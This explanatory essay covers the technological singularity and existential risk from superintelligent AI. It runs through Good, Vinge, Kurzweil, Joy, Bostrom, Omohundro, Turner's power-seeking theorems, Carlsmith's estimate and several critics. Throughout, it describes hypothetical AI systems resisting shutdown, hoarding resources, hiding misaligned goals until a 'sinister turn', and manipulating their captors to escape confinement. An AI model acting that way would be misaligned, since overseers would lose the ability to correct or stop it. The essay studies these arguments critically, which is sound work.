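# The technological singularity as a threat to humanity, and whether public discussion of technology neglects its harms

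## What the technological singularity is, and the two claims made about it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines more intelligent than people would drive technological change, and humans could no longer foresee or control its course. Writers borrowed the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no defined value, as with 1/x when x is zero. Some writers expect disease and perhaps death to end after the technological singularity, while others expect the human species to end.

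Most accounts of the singularity involve recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system that is good at designing AI systems builds a better one, which builds a better one still. If each round made the next one faster, machine intelligence would rise very quickly, in what is called an intelligence explosion. Researchers disagree about whether the rounds would speed up or slow down. An intelligence explosion would produce a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could occur without any deaths, for example if people lived under machines they could never overrule.

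None of these definitions includes sentience, the capacity to have feelings or experiences. Intelligence and sentience don't always go together. A chess program can beat every living grandmaster but, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing, while a mouse feels pain but will never learn chess. The argument that intelligent machines are dangerous does not require them to be sentient, though films tend to portray machines that become conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) declined to assume that intelligent machines will be conscious, and still held that people underrate the likelihood of an intelligence explosion, because many different paths lead to one. Sentience would matter much more to how people ought to treat such a machine than to what the machine could do to them.

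### The idea from von Neumann to Kurzweil

The oldest known report of the word in this sense is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found computing, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and its effects on human life. The acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam mentioned no date, mechanism or thinking machine. The wording is Ulam's, not von Neumann's, and Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft in haste. He also remembered that von Neumann had wrongly expected a calamity almost immediately after the Second World War. The sentence is good evidence that the two men discussed runaway technological change, but it establishes little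 else.

The fear of machines cleverer than people dates back to at least 1951. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing's warning from that year that a machine able to think might think better than people do. Turing thought that humans would feel humbled as a species even if they could keep such machines subservient by cutting the power now and then.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, combined the hope and the fear in one argument. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) reasoned that once people had a machine good enough at design, they could have it design a better one. Machines would then take over every problem of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines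 handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people, an early form of the idea now called alignment.

Good (1966) set the reasoning out more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which many later writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could improve on the machines people had designed, including itself. Good inferred that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human minds far behind. People would need to invent nothing more after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". It is plausible that such a machine could design a better one, but the definition does not establish how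 much better or how soon, and an "explosion" depends on both.

Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this passage often drop the condition. They also tend to drop the paper's first sentence, in which Good, writing during the Cold War, made human survival depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998, in a biographical note for an award, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping a takeover by the machines. The note is a few playful lines that nobody read aloud at the ceremony, so it is weak evidence of a considered retraction. In it, Good did not withdraw his prediction of an intelligence explosion, but he gave up on the machine being docile.

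Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its current meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and he thought that von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind. He saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He drew an analogy with evolution, in which animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such trials at far higher speeds would open a comparable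 gap above humans, and that every forecasting model would fail at that point.

Vinge complained that Good had foreseen the runaway but not pursued its worst consequences. He argued that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. He also doubted that it could be confined, and compared it to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely devise advice that seemed helpful to the captors but led to escape. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, so competitors would build machines without them, and a ban would only ensure that somebody else built one first. Vinge therefore counted physical extinction among the possible results. The same paper also describes an optimistic version, in which people shape the event, live as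 long as they like and continue to make progress. He thought the new era would be too different to be called good or evil.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the hopeful version famous, mainly through his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He repeated both dates in 2024. His case rests more on a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns than on a single self-improving machine. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that people forecast badly because they assume the present pace will continue, when the rate of major technical shifts itself doubles about every decade. He estimated that the twenty-first century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the starting pace. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate depends entirely on the doubling: ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the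 starting pace come to 20,460 years. An exponential curve also never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense, however steep it becomes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute to study the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2007 that these definitions are incompatible. Kurzweil projects a smooth curve through the arrival of superhuman machines, while Good expected a sudden upswing and Vinge held that nobody can forecast past the event. Usage has since grown looser. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but he described it as part of one exponential with no decisive tipping point, whereas Vinge described a break.

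Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all assume that machines will eventually be better than people at making machines. Those who are hopeful about this and those who fear it disagree about whether anyone could control the result. The Singularity Institute argued that even a machine without malice could be a threat if it were indifferent to people who need scarce resources.

### Joy, Kurzweil and the case for giving technology up

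In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* ran a cover story, *Why the future doesn't need us*, by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and the philosopher John Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, which described near-immortality through robotics. Joy read it and felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the danger. Although the book was written to promote the hopeful version of the singularity, it included a fearful passage that troubled Joy most. The passage described people handing more and more decisions to machines, because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Kurzweil had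 taken it from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

Joy's argument covered robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms). He thought these differed from earlier dangers because a single robot or engineered microbe could make copies of itself, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Building a nuclear weapon had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, while the new technologies might require only knowledge. He thought an intelligent robot would be possible by 2030, and that a robot species would be a small step beyond it. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Both estimates are personal judgements. Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing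 the technologies that are too dangerous and stop seeking certain kinds of knowledge, much as the United States had unilaterally given up biological weapons.

Joy's second complaint was that public discussion of the dangers had been "clearly inadequate". Clear warnings had existed for years, he wrote, but hardly anyone had publicised them. He thought money was part of the reason, since nobody profits from advertising a danger. He also blamed scientists and technologists for failing to grasp the consequences of their inventions while they were caught up in the excitement of discovery, and he thought that people in general accept new things too readily. When he raised this with people who knew the field, some told him that experts had already written about it, and he asked whether any of that writing had reached the public.

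In his reply, Kurzweil conceded most of the danger. He shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies, had helped bring them to Joy's attention, and often defended Joy against critics who thought such machines impossible. But he rejected Joy's remedy of abandoning whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology was the outcome of miniaturisation everywhere, so no one could cancel it like a single project. Abandoning whole fields would also deny treatments to people with cancer, ruin any economy that tried it, and drive the work underground, where terrorists might be the only ones left with the skill. He instead accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule that nanotechnologists should build nothing able to copy itself in a natural environment.

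Kurzweil used the computer virus, which replicates itself, as a test case. He estimated its damage at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill people, and answered that a lethal threat would provoke a much stronger response. It probably would, but defences against computer viruses improved because people survived each outbreak and learned from it, which they could not do after an extinction.

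The exchange is weak evidence that the danger is real, because the two men agreed about it largely by extrapolating from the same trends. In a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid recalled that forecasters in the 1950s had promised a reactor in every home while pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse. That history also weakens Joy's other complaint, since many people voiced dread in that decade. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, a piece for a local newspaper, was still presenting Joy's warning to readers six months later. Kurzweil remarked that the warning had drawn considerable attention, which he attributed to Joy's standing as a technologist. The attention one celebrated essay received doesn't establish what the public usually hears.

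### The two claims

Joy's essay contains two claims. The first is that a superintelligent AI would seriously endanger humans. This claim is conditional on somebody building such a system, and it leaves open whether or when anybody will. Some people say "sentient" instead of "superintelligent", but the danger does not depend on the system being sentient. The second claim is that popular discussion of technology gives more room to its benefits than to its harms. Popular discussion here means what the general public reads, hears and says in news, books, films, advertising, social media and politics. Either claim could be true without the other.

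People who make the second claim often say that the public "neglects" technology's harms, and the word has at least three meanings. For example, a newspaper might print 1,000 stories about AI in a year, of which 600 mention a benefit and 300 mention a harm.

- Harms are mentioned less often than benefits. By this measure the newspaper neglects them, two to one.
- Harms get less attention than the evidence warrants. The tally alone cannot show this: 300 stories might be far too few, or too many if the harms are rare and slight.
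- Everyday harms get coverage but catastrophic ones do not. If 295 of the 300 stories deal with lost jobs, faked pictures and invaded privacy, a reader learns plenty about harm and next to nothing about extinction.

Joy's complaint mixes the last two. He noted that the public was already uneasy about genetically modified food, but he worried about an engineered plague.

Nobody can test the claim about superintelligence directly, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. Philosophical arguments and mathematical models can show what follows from particular assumptions. Experiments and incidents with existing AI systems can provide evidence about some of those assumptions, such as whether an agent ever works around its operators' attempts to stop it. Surveys record what experts believe, but those beliefs are only as good as evidence as the experts' reasons for holding them.

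In content analysis, researchers code a defined set of texts by fixed rules and count the results. This can show whether the texts mention benefits more often than harms, and whether the harms they mention include catastrophe. To show that coverage gives harms less attention than the evidence warrants, researchers must also compare the count with an independent estimate of the harm. That estimate may not exist for a new technology, so the histories of older technologies, whose damage people have had time to measure, are the better place to look. Psychological experiments can suggest why people might play down a danger, but they cannot show whether newspapers do so.

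## Philosophical arguments that a superintelligence would endanger humans

Philosophers and computer scientists have set out the danger in several ways, but most versions rest on four premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence could have almost any goal, including one that takes no account of human welfare.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running, to gather resources and to resist changes to the goal.
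4. A superintelligence could prevail over people who tried to stop it.

If all four are true, a superintelligence with the wrong goal would take what it needed from people, and they could not prevent it. A catastrophe could still be unlikely, because a superintelligence might never have such a goal. Calling a catastrophe likely requires the further claim that developers would often fail to give a superintelligence the goals they intended, and much of the dispute is about this claim. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) begin their restatement of the argument with it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They compare developers to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

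Swoboda and colleagues also include Good's intelligence explosion as a step in the argument. It would make the danger more sudden, but the four premises don't require it. A superintelligence that took engineers fifty years of ordinary work to build would have the same reasons to protect itself as one that appeared within a week, though people would have had longer to prepare. Whether anyone can build one is mostly an engineering question, so the philosophical dispute centres on goals, power and control.

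### Intelligence and goals

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the premise about goals the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The name comes from a graph he pictured, with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, at right angles. He claimed that more or less every point on the graph describes a possible agent. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom's examples of final goals for a machine include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible.

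The thesis depends heavily on his definition of intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A planner that can find the way to make the most paperclips can use the same search to find the way to make the fewest, and improving the search doesn't change the planner's goal.

Bostrom argues that intelligence alone might not stop a being from killing people for paperclips. One might object that a sufficiently clever being would realise that this is wrong and stop. Bostrom's first answer comes from David Hume, who thought that beliefs move nobody to act without a desire. But his argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. An agent might recognise a moral truth and have other desires strong enough to override it, or it might plan superbly and lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher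 Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. He may well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind could not hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that the thesis does not address how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal, though he suspected that calculating pi would be easier to build in than human values. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. This reveals little about what companies will actually build. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a set of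 notes on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, similarly points out that Bostrom supposes in the book that designers *could* give a machine stable and overwhelming final goals, which leaves open whether they would.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) that the premises cannot be validly combined because they use "intelligence" in different senses. People expect to lose control of a superintelligence because they imagine it with general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to examine and revise one's own goals. Orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes goals as given. Müller and Cannon added that if the word has the same sense throughout, at least one of the premises is false.

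A defender of the argument can answer by using the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout and making it broad enough to cover engineering, hacking, persuasion and strategy. A machine could be better than people at all of these without ever doubting its goal. Being able to revise its goals would not guarantee better ones, since it would judge any new goal by the values it already had. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips, for example, would reject a new goal that led to fewer paperclips. This reply answers the charge that the argument is invalid, but a system able enough to be dangerous might still pick up decent values along with its abilities, for instance by learning from human writing.

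### Why different goals would favour the same means

The claim that almost any goal would give an AI reason to survive and acquire resources goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that advanced AI systems would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it would rate any action that allowed this very poorly. More computers and energy would help it play, and its goal would give it no reason to care whom it hurt in getting them. It would also have reason to protect its goal, because a future version that preferred draughts would play less chess.

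Omohundro reduced the survival argument to one sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), and said his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he extended the argument to damage and theft, reasoning that a robot would have reason to store copies of its data in several places and guard against intruders and manipulation. He allowed for exceptions, such as a machine that might deliberately give itself a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, if showing this to rivals would deter them from attacking.

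Bostrom generalised the argument and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources as useful means to many different goals. He noted that survival matters less for software than for people, because a program can copy itself and any copy with the same goal can pursue it.

Even a machine with a modest goal might keep using more resources. Bostrom's example is a machine that sets out to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep raising the probability that it has succeeded by checking them again. Each check adds less than the one before, but the machine has a reason to continue if using extra resources has no downside for it and it has no better use for them. It would stop if its goal included even a small penalty for using resources, or required only 99 per cent certainty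 of success.

From such cases Bostrom concluded that a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove anything that threatened it. In a footnote he wrote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." He thought this applied most clearly to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. One that faced rivals of similar power, or that could not gather resources easily, might lose more than it gained by expanding.

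*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, objects that Omohundro's chess example makes no sense. A chess program searches through chess moves, which don't include guarding its plug, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. This is correct for ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro had in mind a robot whose model of the world includes its own off switch. The search of an AI agent that can browse the web, write code and send messages already includes part of the world.

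In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but objects that Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves from what would help an agent to what it is likely to pursue. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Very few of the people who want money also want to rule the world, so an argument for catastrophe must also show that many intelligent agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

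One answer is that Thorstad's scruples come from values that a badly aligned machine would lack. Such a machine could keep seeking power simply because it had no reason to stop, even if world domination was not its goal, and only one such machine would have to succeed. But this answer assumes a machine with hardly any regard for people. Thorstad points out that a system that valued green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned, but not dangerous. The usefulness of power therefore leads to catastrophe only if developers produce machines whose goals are badly wrong.

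The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked which choices an agent would tend to make if its desires were assigned at random. He found that it would tend to keep its present desires, leave less to chance, and choose what allowed more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results support a prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argued that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with.

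However, random desires may be a poor model of the goals developers would choose. Companies want systems that can run a business or a laboratory for months, and a system can do nearly all such jobs better if it keeps running and has money to spend. Gallow's method could therefore understate the danger, though it could also overstate it, because companies don't want systems that seize other people's property.

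### A small power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this reasoning in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied Markov decision processes, models of an agent that moves between a fixed set of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues asked what optimal policies have in common when the reward function could be almost anything.

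A very small case shows how the argument works. Suppose an agent makes one choice. If it accepts shutdown, it ends in state S for good. If it stays on, it can go to A, B or C and remain there. Chance gives each of the four outcomes a value, independently and from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. The agent knows the values and goes for the highest. No outcome has an advantage over the others, so each is the best with probability 1/4, and

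P(the best outcome requires staying on) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4.

With 999 outcomes open to an agent that stays on, the probability would be 999/1,000.

The result does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Any four different values, such as 9, 6, 4 and 1, can be assigned in 24 ways to shutdown (S) and the three outcomes that require staying on (A, B and C). Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of these, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18. Turner and colleagues' proofs use a general form of this count. Swapping the values of shutdown and A turns each case in which shutdown is best into one in which staying on is best, so shutdown can never be best in more than half of the cases.

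"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power, roughly, as the average value of the best outcome an agent can reach. If each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that average is 1/2 with one outcome to choose from, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. An agent that stays on can reach more outcomes than one that is shut down, so it has more power in this sense. The paper applies similar reasoning to the video game *Pac-Man*, where ghosts chase the player and "game over" is a state with no way out. Most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own scoring.

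The example assumes that the agent never makes a mistake, that it cares only about where it ends up, and that its values are assigned at random. The result depends mostly on the last assumption. Developers try to choose a system's goals, and if their training reliably made an agent value shutdown on request, the figure of three in four would be irrelevant. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) lists this point among sceptics' objections: "An AI is not Pulled at Random from the Mind Design Space". Yampolskiy likens the sceptics to people who deny climate change, although he concedes that the evidence about superintelligence is weaker, since nobody can test a system that does not exist. The sceptics' objection is fair when applied to the theorems. Turner and colleagues themselves note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they suspect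 it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

The example also contains no people, so an agent that stays on and goes to A harms no one. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when this happens. Turner later wrote that he sometimes thought about retracting the paper because readers might take results about optimal policies as a forecast of what training produces.

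Another weakness Thorstad found is that the result depends on how one counts outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If shutdown in the small example led to five different dreams, there would be eight outcomes, and the agent would need to stay on to reach the best one in only three cases out of eight. By the logic of the theorem, developers could make a machine accept shutdown by giving it enough dreams. A clever machine would more likely regard all the dreams as much the same, which would mean that the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

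As a defender can point out, a machine that stays on surely has more possibilities open to it than one that is off, however one labels them. But how valuable those possibilities are to the machine depends on its goal. The theorem gives good reason to expect trouble from a goal picked blindly, but much less reason to expect it from one that people have worked to instil.

### How training could produce the wrong goals

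In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers using present methods set an AI's goals more or less blindly. Soares runs the institute that Yudkowsky founded.

The arguments start from the fact that engineers train modern AI systems rather than write them line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the system's score on its training tasks. Nobody can read those numbers and find out what the system will aim at. A good score does not reveal the aim either, because many different aims can produce the same behaviour in training.

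Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it left humans with a taste for sweet food and sex that once served that end. When people later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, they kept following their tastes and had fewer children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to pursue whatever odd preferences its training leaves in it in much the same way, and they think hardly any of those preferences would require a world full of healthy, free people. The superintelligence could endanger people without hating them, because it would have other uses for the energy and matter on which they depend.

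Developers also would not get to learn from their mistakes, because a method tested on weak systems would have to work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everybody will die, and they call for an international halt.

Training has left simple systems with unintended aims. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In a setting with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests, an error researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Developers can also mistakenly reward a stand-in for what they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials.

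Thorstad thinks such failures depend on systems too simple to understand their instructions. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models understand what people mean, but one model's answer to a question doesn't show what a far more capable system would do if it had the means. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence to understand human wishes perfectly well, but they doubt it would care about those wishes.

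The comparison with evolution has a weakness too. Natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers can choose the training examples, test the result, and start again if they dislike it. But they can correct only the faults they notice, and a system that had the wrong goal and understood its situation would have reason to hide that goal. The comparison is a good reason to expect that training will produce some goals nobody intended, but it does not show that every such goal would be lethal, which would have to be true for the book's title to be correct.

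### Whether a superintelligence could prevail

Swoboda and colleagues summarise the usual argument that humans would lose. A superintelligence would be better than people at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses in computer systems, so it could foresee and counter whatever they tried.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean harmless or unimportant. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans owe much of their power to tools and institutions that took thousands of years to build. An AI system likewise can act only through what people connect it to, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses and governments to take decades to make those connections. Meanwhile,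 operators can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the paperclip story assumes someone will give a machine enormous power before it has proved reliable in small matters.

Bostrom had already explained why a trial period might not help. A machine built to calculate pi would cooperate with people as long as that was the best way to do so, but once it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a cut-off does not depend on the machine having good intentions. But much of their confidence in monitoring comes from their doubt that AI will become superintelligent in the sense Bostrom's argument assumes. Their essay gives stronger reasons to doubt that such a system will arrive soon than to think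 people would be safe if it did.

### Whether the machine must be sentient

The philosopher John Searle thought the fear of superintelligence was a confusion. In *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, he argued that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them and have no beliefs, desires or motives. He held that a machine would have to be conscious to rise up out of malice, and he therefore saw no danger of computers deciding to kill people.

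Even if Searle is right about consciousness, a superintelligence could still be dangerous. A heat-seeking missile has no desire to hit an aircraft, but it still endangers the pilot. Russell made the same point in *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagined inspecting a program's code and finding that, when run, it would form and carry out a plan that would destroy humanity. Learning that the program was also conscious would not change anyone's prediction of what it would do. Saying that a system "wants" something can just mean that it selects actions according to how likely they are to bring that thing about. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody supposes that they have a drive to do so.

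Perhaps anything that can plan as well as a person must be conscious. If so, a machine that planned that well would be conscious, and Searle's objection would not apply to it.

The objection applies to some writers. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion tie the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or something similar. One author expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues complain that such authors tend to assume machine consciousness without showing how it could arise. The complaint is fair, but it does not apply to Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot protects itself only in order to play chess.

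If a superintelligent machine were sentient and could suffer, it would have interests of its own, so switching it off or altering its goals might wrong it. People might then hesitate to do either, even when their safety required it. Sentience would not determine how the machine treated people, since sentient creatures can be kind or cruel.

### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He relied less than earlier writers on recursive self-improvement or on a single machine coming to dominate the world.

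| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems that can plan and act become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
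| This grows until humanity has lost all its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5 per cent, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The multiplication is valid only because each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true. People have more reason to expect the worst if misaligned systems are already seizing power, so an estimate of the fifth claim's probability that ignored the earlier claims would be too low.

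The answer also depends on how one divides the argument. Suppose somebody tends to give every plausible step a probability of 80 per cent. The product is 51 per cent with three steps, 26 per cent with six and 7 per cent with twelve, though the argument has not changed. To keep the product the same, someone who splits an 80 per cent step into two equally likely parts would have to give each part about 89 per cent, but few people adjust their numbers so carefully. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the same argument differently. For example, it includes a separate claim that some systems will be aware that they are AI systems and will know whether they are still in training.

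Dividing the question into steps can just as easily make disaster look likely. Suppose humanity will survive only if six safeguards all hold, and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding. The probability of disaster is then 74 per cent. Carlsmith acknowledged that he was attaching subjective probabilities to imprecise claims. His figure is useful mainly for helping readers find the step they disagree with, and is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

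### The literature and its critics

Bareis and colleagues think that calculations like Carlsmith's, one of their main targets, give guesses an air of objectivity. They searched two large databases of academic journals on 27 September 2024 and found 233 items. After they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, 81 remained, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which AI depends, and most treated the technology as though it developed by itself. Bareis and colleagues name Thorstad's paper on the limits to AI growth as one of the few exceptions. They conclude that the scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should put first.

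This conclusion goes further than their evidence. The review describes how authors argue, and a weak argument can have a true conclusion. It mostly uses phrases such as "a considerable proportion" instead of counts, so readers cannot tell how many of the 81 papers share a given fault. It also leaves out books, where Bostrom, Russell, and Yudkowsky and Soares made their fullest cases, and the reviewers admit that many critics publish outside the two databases. Shortages of chips and money affect whether and when anyone could build a superintelligence, but have little bearing on what it would do afterwards.

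Bareis and colleagues also worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. Its supporters say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, and lets technology executives steer the debate away from problems such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that there is no evidence that such talk caused the investment boom. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. They are not neutral, since one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but they are right that critics need to show cause and effect.

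Even if the Distraction Argument succeeded, it would not refute the four premises, because a true warning can still draw attention away from other things. The argument does conflict with Joy's complaint that the public heard too little about catastrophe, since these critics think that talk of catastrophe crowds out discussion of everyday harms.

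## Mathematical models of AI improving AI, and what has been measured

Good's intelligence explosion would happen only if each improvement came sooner than the last. If each one took twice as long as the one before, progress would soon slow to a crawl. Economists and AI researchers have used equations to work out what would lead to each outcome. The simplest treats a system's capability as a single number, I:

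dI/dt = k·I^p

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability grows. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent p expresses how much present capability helps with further progress. If p is 0, it doesn't help, and capability rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, which makes growth exponential. As capability rises, the percentage rate of growth falls if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1.

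Suppose capability starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year, so that growth begins at 50 per cent a year whatever the exponent.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | no finite value |

For any p above 1, the solution becomes infinite at a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. That time is I0^(1−p)/(k(p−1)), where I0 is the starting capability. With p = 1.5, it is 1/(0.5 × 0.5), or four years. The first doubling takes 1.17 years and each later one takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

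No real machine could follow the curve to the end. The later doublings would have to take less than a second, and then less than a billionth of a second, while chips, electricity and the speed of signals are all finite. Some limit would bring p down before the fourth year. A writer for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, also ruled out infinite growth and added that even exponential growth need not be explosive. A savings account that pays 1 per cent interest grows exponentially, but slowly. But p could stay above 1 for a while before the limits lowered it, and a sixteenfold rise in three years might be enough to cause trouble.

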